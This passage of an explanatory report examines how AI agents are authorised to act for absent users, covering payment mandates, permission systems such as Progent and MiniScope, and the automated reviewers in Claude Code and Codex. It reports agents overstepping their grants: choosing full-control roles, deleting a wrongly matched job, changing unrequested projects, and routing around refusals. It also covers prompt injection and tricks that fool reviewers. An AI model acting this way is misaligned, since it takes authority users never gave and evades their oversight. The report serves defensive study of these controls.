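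The missing arrival time is a serious gap, because a cheap seat on the wrong flight is useless to the traveller. The standard checkout constraints can limit a purchase to certain merchants and specific items. That works for a pair of shoes in one of two colours, but at 10 p.m. the traveller doesn't know which seats will be on sale at midnight. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, so an airline could add one for arrival times, but other merchants would have to support it too. A merchant who can't tell whether an item meets the user's request may ask the user to come back and confirm, which would leave a sleeping traveller without a ticket until morning.

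The budget works for repeated purchases only if whoever checks it adds up all earlier payments under the same mandate. To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule seems to conflict with the option to use one payment mandate several times, which the traveller's second booking depends on.

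Confusion over units could also cause errors. AP2 defines the limit on each payment in cents, although one of its examples gives 100.50, while its example of a budget is 1000.00 with the currency set to dollars. A developer who assumed that budgets were also in cents might write the traveller's $600 budget as 60000 and authorise $60,000.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. The traveller would need a longer mandate, since a seat may become available at any time during the night. The current version of AP2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

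A signed mandate is also weaker proof of consent than it may appear. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that the signature can come from the user's credential or from a trusted agent provider's key. If the provider signs, everyone else has to take its word that the user agreed.

Mandates also don't ensure that the agent chooses well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out, about an earlier version of AP2, that the protocol secures what the agent executes but does not constrain how it decides. A manipulated web page could persuade the assistant to buy a $399 seat when a better one costs $200, and the purchase would still pass every check.

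UK banks have used similar caps for several years in variable recurring payments. The customer approves the arrangement once with their bank, and a payment firm can then take varying amounts without asking each time. The Competition and Markets Authority first required the largest banks to support this for "sweeping", in which customers move money between their own accounts. The customer's consent sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a month, and may include an end date. The bank enforces these limits, so a faulty agent can't exceed them.

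The main difference is that a periodic cap resets. A limit of £600 a month allows £7,200 over a year, whereas the traveller's $600 limit covers the whole job. The bank also doesn't check what the money buys. Variable recurring payments are therefore good at limiting how much an agent can take from an account, but they can't ensure that it books a morning flight rather than an evening one.

### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

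Payment systems can't control an agent's emails or files, so researchers have built more general ways to enforce narrow grants. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each tool call and its arguments, meaning the details the agent supplies, such as a recipient or a price. A rule for the traveller might be:

allow book_flight when price ≤ 400 and airport is in the approved list; otherwise return an error

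Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, alert the user, or return an error so that the agent tries something else. It returns an error by default, which suits an absent user because the rest of the work can continue.

Users don't have to write the rules. A language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, which can prove whether one set of rules is stricter than another, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

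A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change can take effect without approval only if the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. In the researchers' example, an agent learns the user's Slack name and narrows its permission so that it can send messages only to that name. Later, a malicious email asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the email leads the model that drafts the rules to propose allowing this, the change would add a new permission, so it can't take effect without approval.

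Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent still did its real tasks about as well. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced them to zero.

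These tests used GPT-4o, an older model that is easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, so the gain is smaller for models that resist attacks better. The rules also can't stop an attack that stays within them, such as when a web page steers the agent towards one of several permitted products.

Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions and so needed approval. When the user is away, the system can refuse all expansions, which was the safest of the automatic settings. But some tasks need one. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent has to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. Until it opens the email, it can't know that the list includes posting to Slack, and it can't finish the task without permission to post there.

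Progent's published rules are also limited to testing the details of a single call, with no way to count earlier calls, add up spending or set an expiry. In the flight example, the rule above would block a $410 seat but allow any number of $400 seats, so the booking tool or the payment provider would have to enforce the $600 total.

### Conleash's boundaries around an approval

Progent starts from the user's request, whereas Conleash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, builds up a grant from the user's answers. Suppose an agent asks to search a folder of sales documents. Conleash offers boundaries of different sizes, such as this file or this folder, instead of an "Always allow" that covers the whole search tool. It reuses the approval for later calls inside the boundary and prompts the user again when a call would cross it.

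Conleash compares calls by where their data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. An old approval covers a new call only if the new call falls within it on all four. Permission to read a folder therefore doesn't cover deleting a file there, and permission to email a brochure doesn't cover emailing a tax form.

Users can also state absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending other people files from outside the project folder. Conleash tracks sensitive data as the agent works, so it can enforce such a rule even if the agent compresses a file before trying to send it.

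The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. Conleash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary (95.5%), while "Always allow" detected none. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to identify crossings. It still shows how much a permission for a whole tool can let through during ordinary work.

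On 984 partly synthetic test sequences, the system made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. It was less reliable when a sequence violated a user's prohibition. It got every step right in only 86% of these sequences when they involved one service, and 74% when they involved several. Some prohibitions depend on knowledge that the system's rules can't express, such as which email addresses belong to people outside the company.

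In a study, 16 participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, which let them limit it, compared with 13.3% when "Always allow" covered the whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash. This suggests that people are more willing to give standing permission when they can limit it, although the sample was small and the tasks were short.

Conleash checks its rules in 8.2 milliseconds, but a language model must first interpret each call, which takes 4.69 seconds. The real sessions averaged about 29 calls, so the checks would add more than two minutes to each session. A developer at the keyboard would notice the delay, but it wouldn't matter to a traveller who is asleep. Prompts are a bigger problem overnight, because a call that crosses a boundary has to wait for approval. Conleash allowed 41.9% of calls in the user study by reusing earlier approvals. Its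 rules also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so they can't enforce the traveller's 12-hour expiry.

### MiniScope's search for the smallest set of privileges

Both of those systems add new rules on top of what services offer. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work with the OAuth scopes that services already have and look for the smallest set that covers a task. The agent submits a plan listing the tools it needs. MiniScope treats a scope that permits more tools as more sensitive, and gives it a higher cost. In outline, it then solves this problem:

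minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, so that at least one chosen scope permits each tool in the plan

MiniScope prompts the user to grant any required scopes they haven't already granted. It blocks any call outside the granted scopes and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent so that the agent can't bypass the check.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When commercial language models were asked to choose the permissions themselves, they found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, compared with 20–34% for open models. MiniScope's calculation also showed that six real connectors had more access than they needed. It added 1–7% to the running time.

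In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users of MiniScope had to confirm permissions at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. MiniScope also can't protect users from what an agent does within a granted scope. If the smallest available scope for sending mail covers every recipient, an agent with that scope can write to anyone.

There may be no single smallest set of scopes for a task. For example, one scope might let an agent read all mail, while another lets it read and relabel mail in a single folder. Either would let the agent find a cancellation notice in that folder, but the first exposes more messages and the second allows more actions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. When it isn't, the weights a developer assigned to the scopes determine which risk the user takes.

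No single mechanism can enforce the whole flight grant. MiniScope chooses among OAuth scopes, so it shares their limits.

| Limit | OAuth scopes | Progent | Conleash | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where passport details may go | No | Yes, for each call | Yes | No |
| $400 a booking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| $600 in total | No | No | No | Yes |
| 12-hour expiry | Through the tokens | No | No | Yes |
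| Arrival by 12:30 p.m. | No | Yes, if the call includes the time | No | Only with an added constraint |

A workable system would probably combine them, using AP2 or the bank to limit spending and a system like Progent to limit the data and the choice of flight.

### Narrow grants stall and broad grants let mistakes through

At midnight, the last suitable seat might cost $410, slightly over the limit, or leave from an airport the traveller forgot to list. A strict grant blocks either booking, and the traveller misses the meeting over a difference they would have accepted at once. A grant for "whatever it takes" would get them there, but it would also allow a $4,000 seat.

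Better software can't remove this trade-off, because a rule can't tell a welcome surprise from an unwelcome one unless someone has described the difference. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents therefore need authority that can change during a task. Relying on the agent to restrain itself within a broad grant is risky. In a test the paper cites, covering 11 agents and 544 scenarios, 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

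User convenience is also hard to combine with reliable enforcement. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems they surveyed, including Progent and MiniScope, fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Users may also avoid deciding in advance. In Yan's experiment, they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which leaves those decisions unsettled when the user is away.

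*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging these systems by how often they block legitimate actions and how much work they create for users, as well as the attacks they stop. On those measures, Progent's results don't fully show how well it would work overnight. Its main tests approved every expansion automatically, which an absent user might not want, and the 6% of changes that needed approval could include one that the whole task depends on.

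The traveller can reduce the problem by loosening the limits that add little to the worst case. Raising the limit per booking from $400 to $600 lets the assistant buy the $410 seat, and the total limit still caps spending at $600. The risk is that the assistant might overpay for a single ticket and have nothing left if the airline cancels again. Adding a second departure airport carries even less risk. Allowing the assistant to use any travel site would make the worst case worse, because the passport details could go to companies the traveller has never heard of, even though the spending limit stays the same.

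Some surprises will still fall outside the grant. The traveller can prepare for these by permitting a harmless next step, such as a free hold on a seat that is slightly over the price limit. If the airline doesn't offer holds, the assistant can only list the seat in its morning report, and someone else may have bought it by then.

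## Letting software answer for the absent user

An agent with a narrow grant stalls when something unexpected happens, such as a suitable seat costing $10 more than the grant allows. Two kinds of software can now decide such cases while the user is away. An automated reviewer judges actions that fixed rules don't settle, and a preference predictor uses the user's earlier answers to predict what they would have said. The evidence for reviewers comes mostly from coding, and for predictors mostly from sharing personal data, rather than from tasks like booking flights.

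### What Claude Code's reviewer sees

Claude Code's auto mode began as a preview for Team customers on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes it as one in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". The software first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. A separate model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, judges most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

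According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Leaving out the explanations stops the agent from using them to get an action approved, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed, and leaving out the results keeps out malicious text from web pages and files. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent if they seem to contain an attack.

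The classifier loses some useful context this way. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

### How it interprets the user's words

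By default, the classifier blocks a long list of actions, including sending sensitive data to outsiders, deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off security logs and changing live systems. A request from the user can lift many of these blocks, so the classifier has to decide what the user authorised. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

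One user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to someone else. In another case, Claude was supposed to arrange read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic's internal classifier stopped it.

Approvals have to be specific. A force-push overwrites a project's shared history, and writing "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on it. The user has to name the branch, the version of the project that the agent may overwrite. The approval then covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Some blocks remain whatever the user writes. For example, the classifier always blocks certain ways of sending data outside, so the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

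Users can also add restrictions. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude decides that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost when the conversation is compacted, as seems to have happened with Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

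### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions the reason is only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The agent then keeps working. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the usual prompts return. It resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. A user who leaves a session running overnight may therefore find it waiting for approval in the morning.

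Some runs, such as those started by a script, can't prompt anyone. In March, Anthropic said that the software ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This lets the agent finish harmless parts of the job, but an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions can now continue after the twentieth block. If the classifier returns no verdict, perhaps because a server timed out, the software denies the action.

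Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions. This suits an absent user, but Claude then makes more guesses for the classifier to check.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. A second agent judges requests that would otherwise go to a person, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts.

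The reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier. It usually reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but it's also more exposed to malicious text and to the agent's own arguments.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
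| Tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible when relevant |
| The agent's explanations | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible, except for private reasoning |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Prompts the user, or continues if it can't | Ends the agent's turn |

A Codex user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

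Auto-review doesn't cover every unattended run. Codex automations that use the "never" approval policy produce no approval requests to review, so if a user gives such an automation full access, auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### From option to default

Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026, and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it beyond coding. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

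From version 2.1.283, Claude Code sessions on all plans start in auto mode in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, are an exception. Scripted runs also start in manual mode from version 2.1.302, and the software denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it.

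### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode's classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. The second check removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

| Test | Error | After the quick check | After both checks |
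|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Long unattended runs are practical because false blocks are rare. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, 93% of 18-action runs would finish without one, and after a false block the agent usually only has to try again. When 5% of actions need a person's approval, only 40% of 18-action runs finish unattended.

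The 17% figure is much less certain, because it represents about nine misses. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. It could also treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

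Anthropic warned at launch that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous, and independent testing on ambiguous requests found that some did.

Later tests had better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. The classifier then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also improved on a set Apollo had kept back. In that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% doesn't predict what share of attacks the classifier misses in ordinary use.

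Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who allow it to use their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

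This supports auto mode, but less strongly than the gap suggests. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or more experience. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the overall rates of harm depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so the comparison can't rule this out.

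Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's Auto-review partly on synthetic cases. They report that it caught 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including attacks that delete or tamper with data lowers the second figure to 90.2%, though the researchers say most of the extra misses weren't serious. They also found ways to trick Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it may not stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

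The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave OpenAI's sandbox. The researchers treat this as a measure of convenience, comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. Since people often approve requests out of habit, agreement with them doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the models resisted nearly all attacks without the classifier's help.

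The test gives a better idea of what Codex's protections add. With full access, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, more than three times the rate with Auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to Auto-review alone. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and that version may perform differently.

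The planted-command study remains the best evidence that automated review can catch more than a typical user does, but it does not show whether the user agreed to an action.

### Predicting the user's answer

Predicting the user's choices addresses their wishes more directly. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

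The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. The first uses collaborative filtering, a method from recommendation systems, to find people who made similar choices and predict that the user will choose as they did. The second is a language model that receives the user's earlier decisions, age range, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy, along with the first part's most confident predictions. The model returns an answer and a confidence score.

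The predictor was right 85.1% of the time on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. A program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time, because that is how often participants had agreed to share. With no earlier decisions from the user, the predictor's accuracy was only 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. Earlier decisions from one to four scenarios raised it to 77.7%. Even with the full history, the predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants wanted to withhold.

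The predictor can be more accurate if it answers only when its confidence is high. At a strict threshold, 94.4% of its answers were right, but it answered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user, which is little help if the user is asleep. If a booking needed five pieces of personal data and each had an independent 25.9% chance of a confident answer, the predictor would answer all five in only about 0.1% of bookings.

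The predictor was also least accurate on data that the traveller's assistant would need, at 59.1% for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers. Most of these errors were refusals, and it refused to share payment details in 87.5% of the cases where participants would have allowed it. An assistant relying on it overnight would usually protect the traveller's card details but fail to buy the ticket.

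Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. For data that the task required, participants gave those answers only about 45% of the time. Otherwise, they decided for that occasion and wanted the assistant to ask again, so the study doesn't show that software can predict people's choices when they want to decide case by case. A predictor that answers in those cases overrides the user's clearly stated wish to be asked.

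### Why repeated approval is a poor guide

Participants in the prediction study chose "always" or "never" deliberately, after questions about privacy had made them more cautious. A predictor in a real product would probably learn from ordinary clicks on "allow", which users may make only because they are tired.

Salerno and colleagues found many signs of this in their interviews and survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

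The researchers conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that someone wants software to make the same choice in future. The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for other users. But the warning applies even if only a substantial minority approve by reflex, because a predictor trained on their clicks will learn to approve too much, and the user will no longer have even a small chance of noticing something wrong before the approval is given.

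The effect of a refusal is also hard to judge. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Both automated reviewers tell the agent to look for a safer alternative after a denial, so an absent user could face the same uncertainty the next morning.

### Whether this counts as consent

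If the traveller turns on an automated reviewer before going to bed, and at midnight it lets the assistant buy a $410 seat, the traveller has agreed to use the reviewer but has not agreed to that particular purchase.

People often treat this kind of agreement as enough when the deputy is human. A manager going on leave may ask a colleague to approve expenses, and doesn't have to consent to each one. On this view, a user who turns on a software reviewer clearly agrees to let it decide, and its decisions carry the user's authority. Anthropic calls its classifier "a substitute for a human approver". The user can also give the classifier instructions, overrule many of its decisions and turn it off.

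One weakness of the comparison is that a reviewer mostly judges whether an action is safe or whether the user probably wanted it, and a safe action can still be unauthorised. One practitioner interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The changes may have been harmless, but nobody had agreed to them. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it leaves the sandbox and its rules unchanged. But when the reviewer approves a request, the agent acts outside the sandbox, and the user hasn't agreed to that action.

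Auto mode's errors further weaken the comparison with a deputy. If the classifier usually detects danger but makes mistakes about what the user agreed to, it is least reliable at the part of a deputy's job that concerns consent. A loose request like the traveller's "get me there in time for the meeting" could cause such mistakes.

Users may also know little about how the reviewer decides. A colleague can explain why they approved an expense, but when Claude Code blocks an action, it usually gives only the name of a rule. It notifies users of blocks but not approvals. Some commercial agents approve actions without telling the user. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents called agents only partly transparent, and 57.9% wanted lasting records of agents' actions.

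Making the reviewer a default weakens the case further, because many users will get auto mode after a single notice rather than choosing it as a manager chooses a deputy. The reviewer also changes over time. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it now normally runs on Sonnet 5 with a longer block list. These changes may well improve it, but the user hasn't meaningfully agreed to the new version.

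Both companies keep some decisions away from their reviewers. In auto mode, a tool's developer can require the user to respond personally, and an organisation can require approval for particular connector tools. Those calls bypass the classifier so that it can't approve what Anthropic calls "a consent step". Codex sends requests to control a new app directly to the user. The designers evidently don't always consider a reviewer's approval equivalent to the user's.

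The deputy comparison is reasonable when the user has deliberately chosen the reviewer and defined what it may decide. For the traveller, the standing grant would still set the limits, and the reviewer could only refuse actions that fall within them. It could stop the assistant from buying a $390 ticket on a website that looks fraudulent, a purchase the price limit would allow. It couldn't approve the $410 seat unless the traveller had also allowed it to go slightly over the limit when no other flight would arrive in time.

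## Withdrawing a grant and answering for what was done under it

The traveller may want to withdraw permission, however they gave it. Suppose they wake at 1:50 a.m., just as the assistant is booking the $240 seat, and decide not to travel. Withdrawing the grant should stop any purchase the assistant hasn't started. Whether it stops this one depends on how far the booking has got and how quickly the withdrawal reaches all the software acting under the grant.

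### How a withdrawal takes effect

1. The user finds the grant. The agent's settings, the travel site's list of connected apps and the phone's privacy settings may each hold part of it, and changing one need not change the others.
2. The user withdraws it. This can be hard even for someone who is awake. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents that found missing or deceptive options for revocation.
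3. The service cancels the token, or the host application deletes the rule. New calls should then fail, although a service that doesn't check with the token's issuer may accept the token until it expires.
4. Running sessions learn of the change, and so do any sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent started to do part of the job.
5. Actions in progress stop or finish.

Suppose the assistant makes one call a minute and a cancelled token keeps working for an hour. The assistant could make 60 more calls after the traveller withdraws the grant. But if the traveller sleeps for eight hours before noticing a problem, the assistant could make 480 calls in that time, and faster cancellation would not prevent them.

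Changing a permission doesn't affect some sessions that are already running. On Anthropic's platform for developers who build their own agents, a session keeps the tool settings it started with, according to Anthropic's *Permission policies*. A developer who switches a tool from "always allow" to "always ask" because an agent is misbehaving must therefore also stop that agent.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. It recommends passing the stop signal down to the sub-agents and checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry.

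It isn't always right to stop every sub-agent, because some may also work for someone else. *VERA* (2026) treats delegations as a graph, in which each link e shows one party authorising another. If reach(G) is the set of agents that have authority through the graph G, withdrawing the link e should remove authority from

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

When a user withdraws a grant, an agent that had authority through it loses that authority if it has no other source for it. If a traveller withdraws an assistant's access, a calendar agent that the traveller authorised separately keeps its access, but a booking agent that got its authority only from the assistant loses it. Simpler methods can cancel too much or too little. Cancelling every agent below the assistant would also cut off the calendar agent, while cancelling only the agents run by one company could miss a booking agent run by another.

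Copies of a permission can also remain usable after the original is withdrawn. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with a supplier. The controlling software then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled and revokes the task's token, and the task's process exits. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reserved action.

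Their remedy gives each grant a version number. Withdrawing the grant retires that version, and every service that can carry out a protected action must then refuse requests that rely on it. The system reports that the old authority is gone, that some of it is still live, or that its status is unknown, and it never treats a lack of reply as success.

Zhu and Wang tested this on their own software with an action that was already scheduled. The action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the grant without telling the services to refuse it. It failed in two runs that retired the grant and told the services to refuse it. It also failed after a restart and when an outdated process tried to use the old grant. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but they involved no outside service. A service that can't refuse old requests or report their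 outcome would leave the user with a "can't tell" result.

### What a withdrawal cannot reverse

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that the effect of a withdrawal has to depend on how far the operation has progressed. For the traveller's booking, it would work roughly like this:

| State of the booking at 1:50 a.m. | Effect of withdrawing the grant |
|---|---|
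| The assistant hasn't requested it | Blocks it |
| It is waiting in a queue | Blocks it only if the software checks the grant again before running it |
| The travel site has the request but hasn't replied | Blocks another attempt, but may not stop this one |
| The site has issued the ticket | None, so the traveller has to cancel the ticket |
| The site has received passport details | None, though the traveller can ask it to delete them |

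The missing reply causes the most confusion, because nobody knows whether the traveller has a ticket. Services often prevent duplicate purchases by giving each request an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. But an agent that gets no reply may try a different site or change the request, so the identifier no longer matches. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the uncertain purchase and counting it against the limit until the service confirms what happened.

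Withdrawing a grant doesn't take back information that someone has already received. Matt Robb could take away Muse's permission to share his address, but the buyer would still know where he lived. *Delegation Rights* proposes that revocation should also trigger duties to delete data or limit how long companies keep it. This would help with data that the agent's provider holds, but not with what the buyer already knows.

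### What Michael and Roesner found

Researchers have given revocation little attention. For their 2026 survey, Michael and Roesner collected 30 papers and proposals on agent permissions and kept the 21 that described a concrete system in which users could have their own policies. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Two of those six, including MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, so users cannot change or revoke a permission during a long overnight run. Another two systems learn from each choice to allow or deny, but users cannot prevent or reverse that learning.

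Most of these systems are research prototypes, and a prototype built to test a security idea may lack the settings page a finished product would have. But several of them turn a single decision into a lasting rule, and a user who can't reverse the rule can't correct a mistake.

The researchers also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. Where an agent offered permissions, the researchers granted a few from a new account, gave it tasks under each available setting, and then revoked the access. They then repeated the task and checked the menus to see whether the revocation had worked.

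The commercial agents generally did better than the research systems at letting users change permissions, but once Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't revoke it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when the researchers reopened them. The only permanent remedies they found were uninstalling the app and, where available, using the operating system's own controls.

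The Claude chatbot had a different problem. It created an email draft without asking, even though its connector was set to "Needs approval" (the other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked"). The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The log entry is much stronger evidence than Claude's explanation, which is weak because a model can't necessarily report how the software around it made a decision. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

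A draft does little harm, since nobody receives it, and Michael and Roesner don't report Claude sending an email this way. The more serious problem is that a user who chose "Needs approval" had no stricter setting except blocking the tool completely.

Both products have changed since the tests, but it is unclear whether the problems remain. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new tasks on individual plans have run in the cloud since 6 October 2026. They can reach a user's files only while the desktop app is open, and the software checks each file against the user's permissions before Claude uses it. Removing a folder might therefore affect every session now, but the guidance doesn't confirm this. Tasks that began on the user's computer before 6 October still run there, so they may behave as before.

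Closing the desktop app cuts off access to local files. But the session keeps running in the cloud, as Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains, so it may still be able to send email through a connector.

Anthropic's instructions for organisations still use the same three names for the connector settings. Hartherz's *Claude*, a developer's setup guide, warns that "Needs approval" counts as permission when auto mode is on. If that is right, users who want to be asked have to check the mode as well as the setting. The researchers found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, but OpenAI's help pages now describe an "Always allow" option.

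### Safeguards after the decision

Revoking a grant can't undo what an agent has done, so users also need ways to discover mistakes, reverse them, and end permissions they have forgotten.

| Safeguard | When the user has to act | What happens while the user sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Whenever they want to check | The software keeps recording |
| Summary on return | When they come back | The summary waits |
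| Delayed execution | Before the delay ends | The action goes ahead unless the delay outlasts the night |
| Undo | Before the change becomes final | The chance may pass |
| Renewal, or removal after disuse | Only to keep the grant | The grant ends on schedule |

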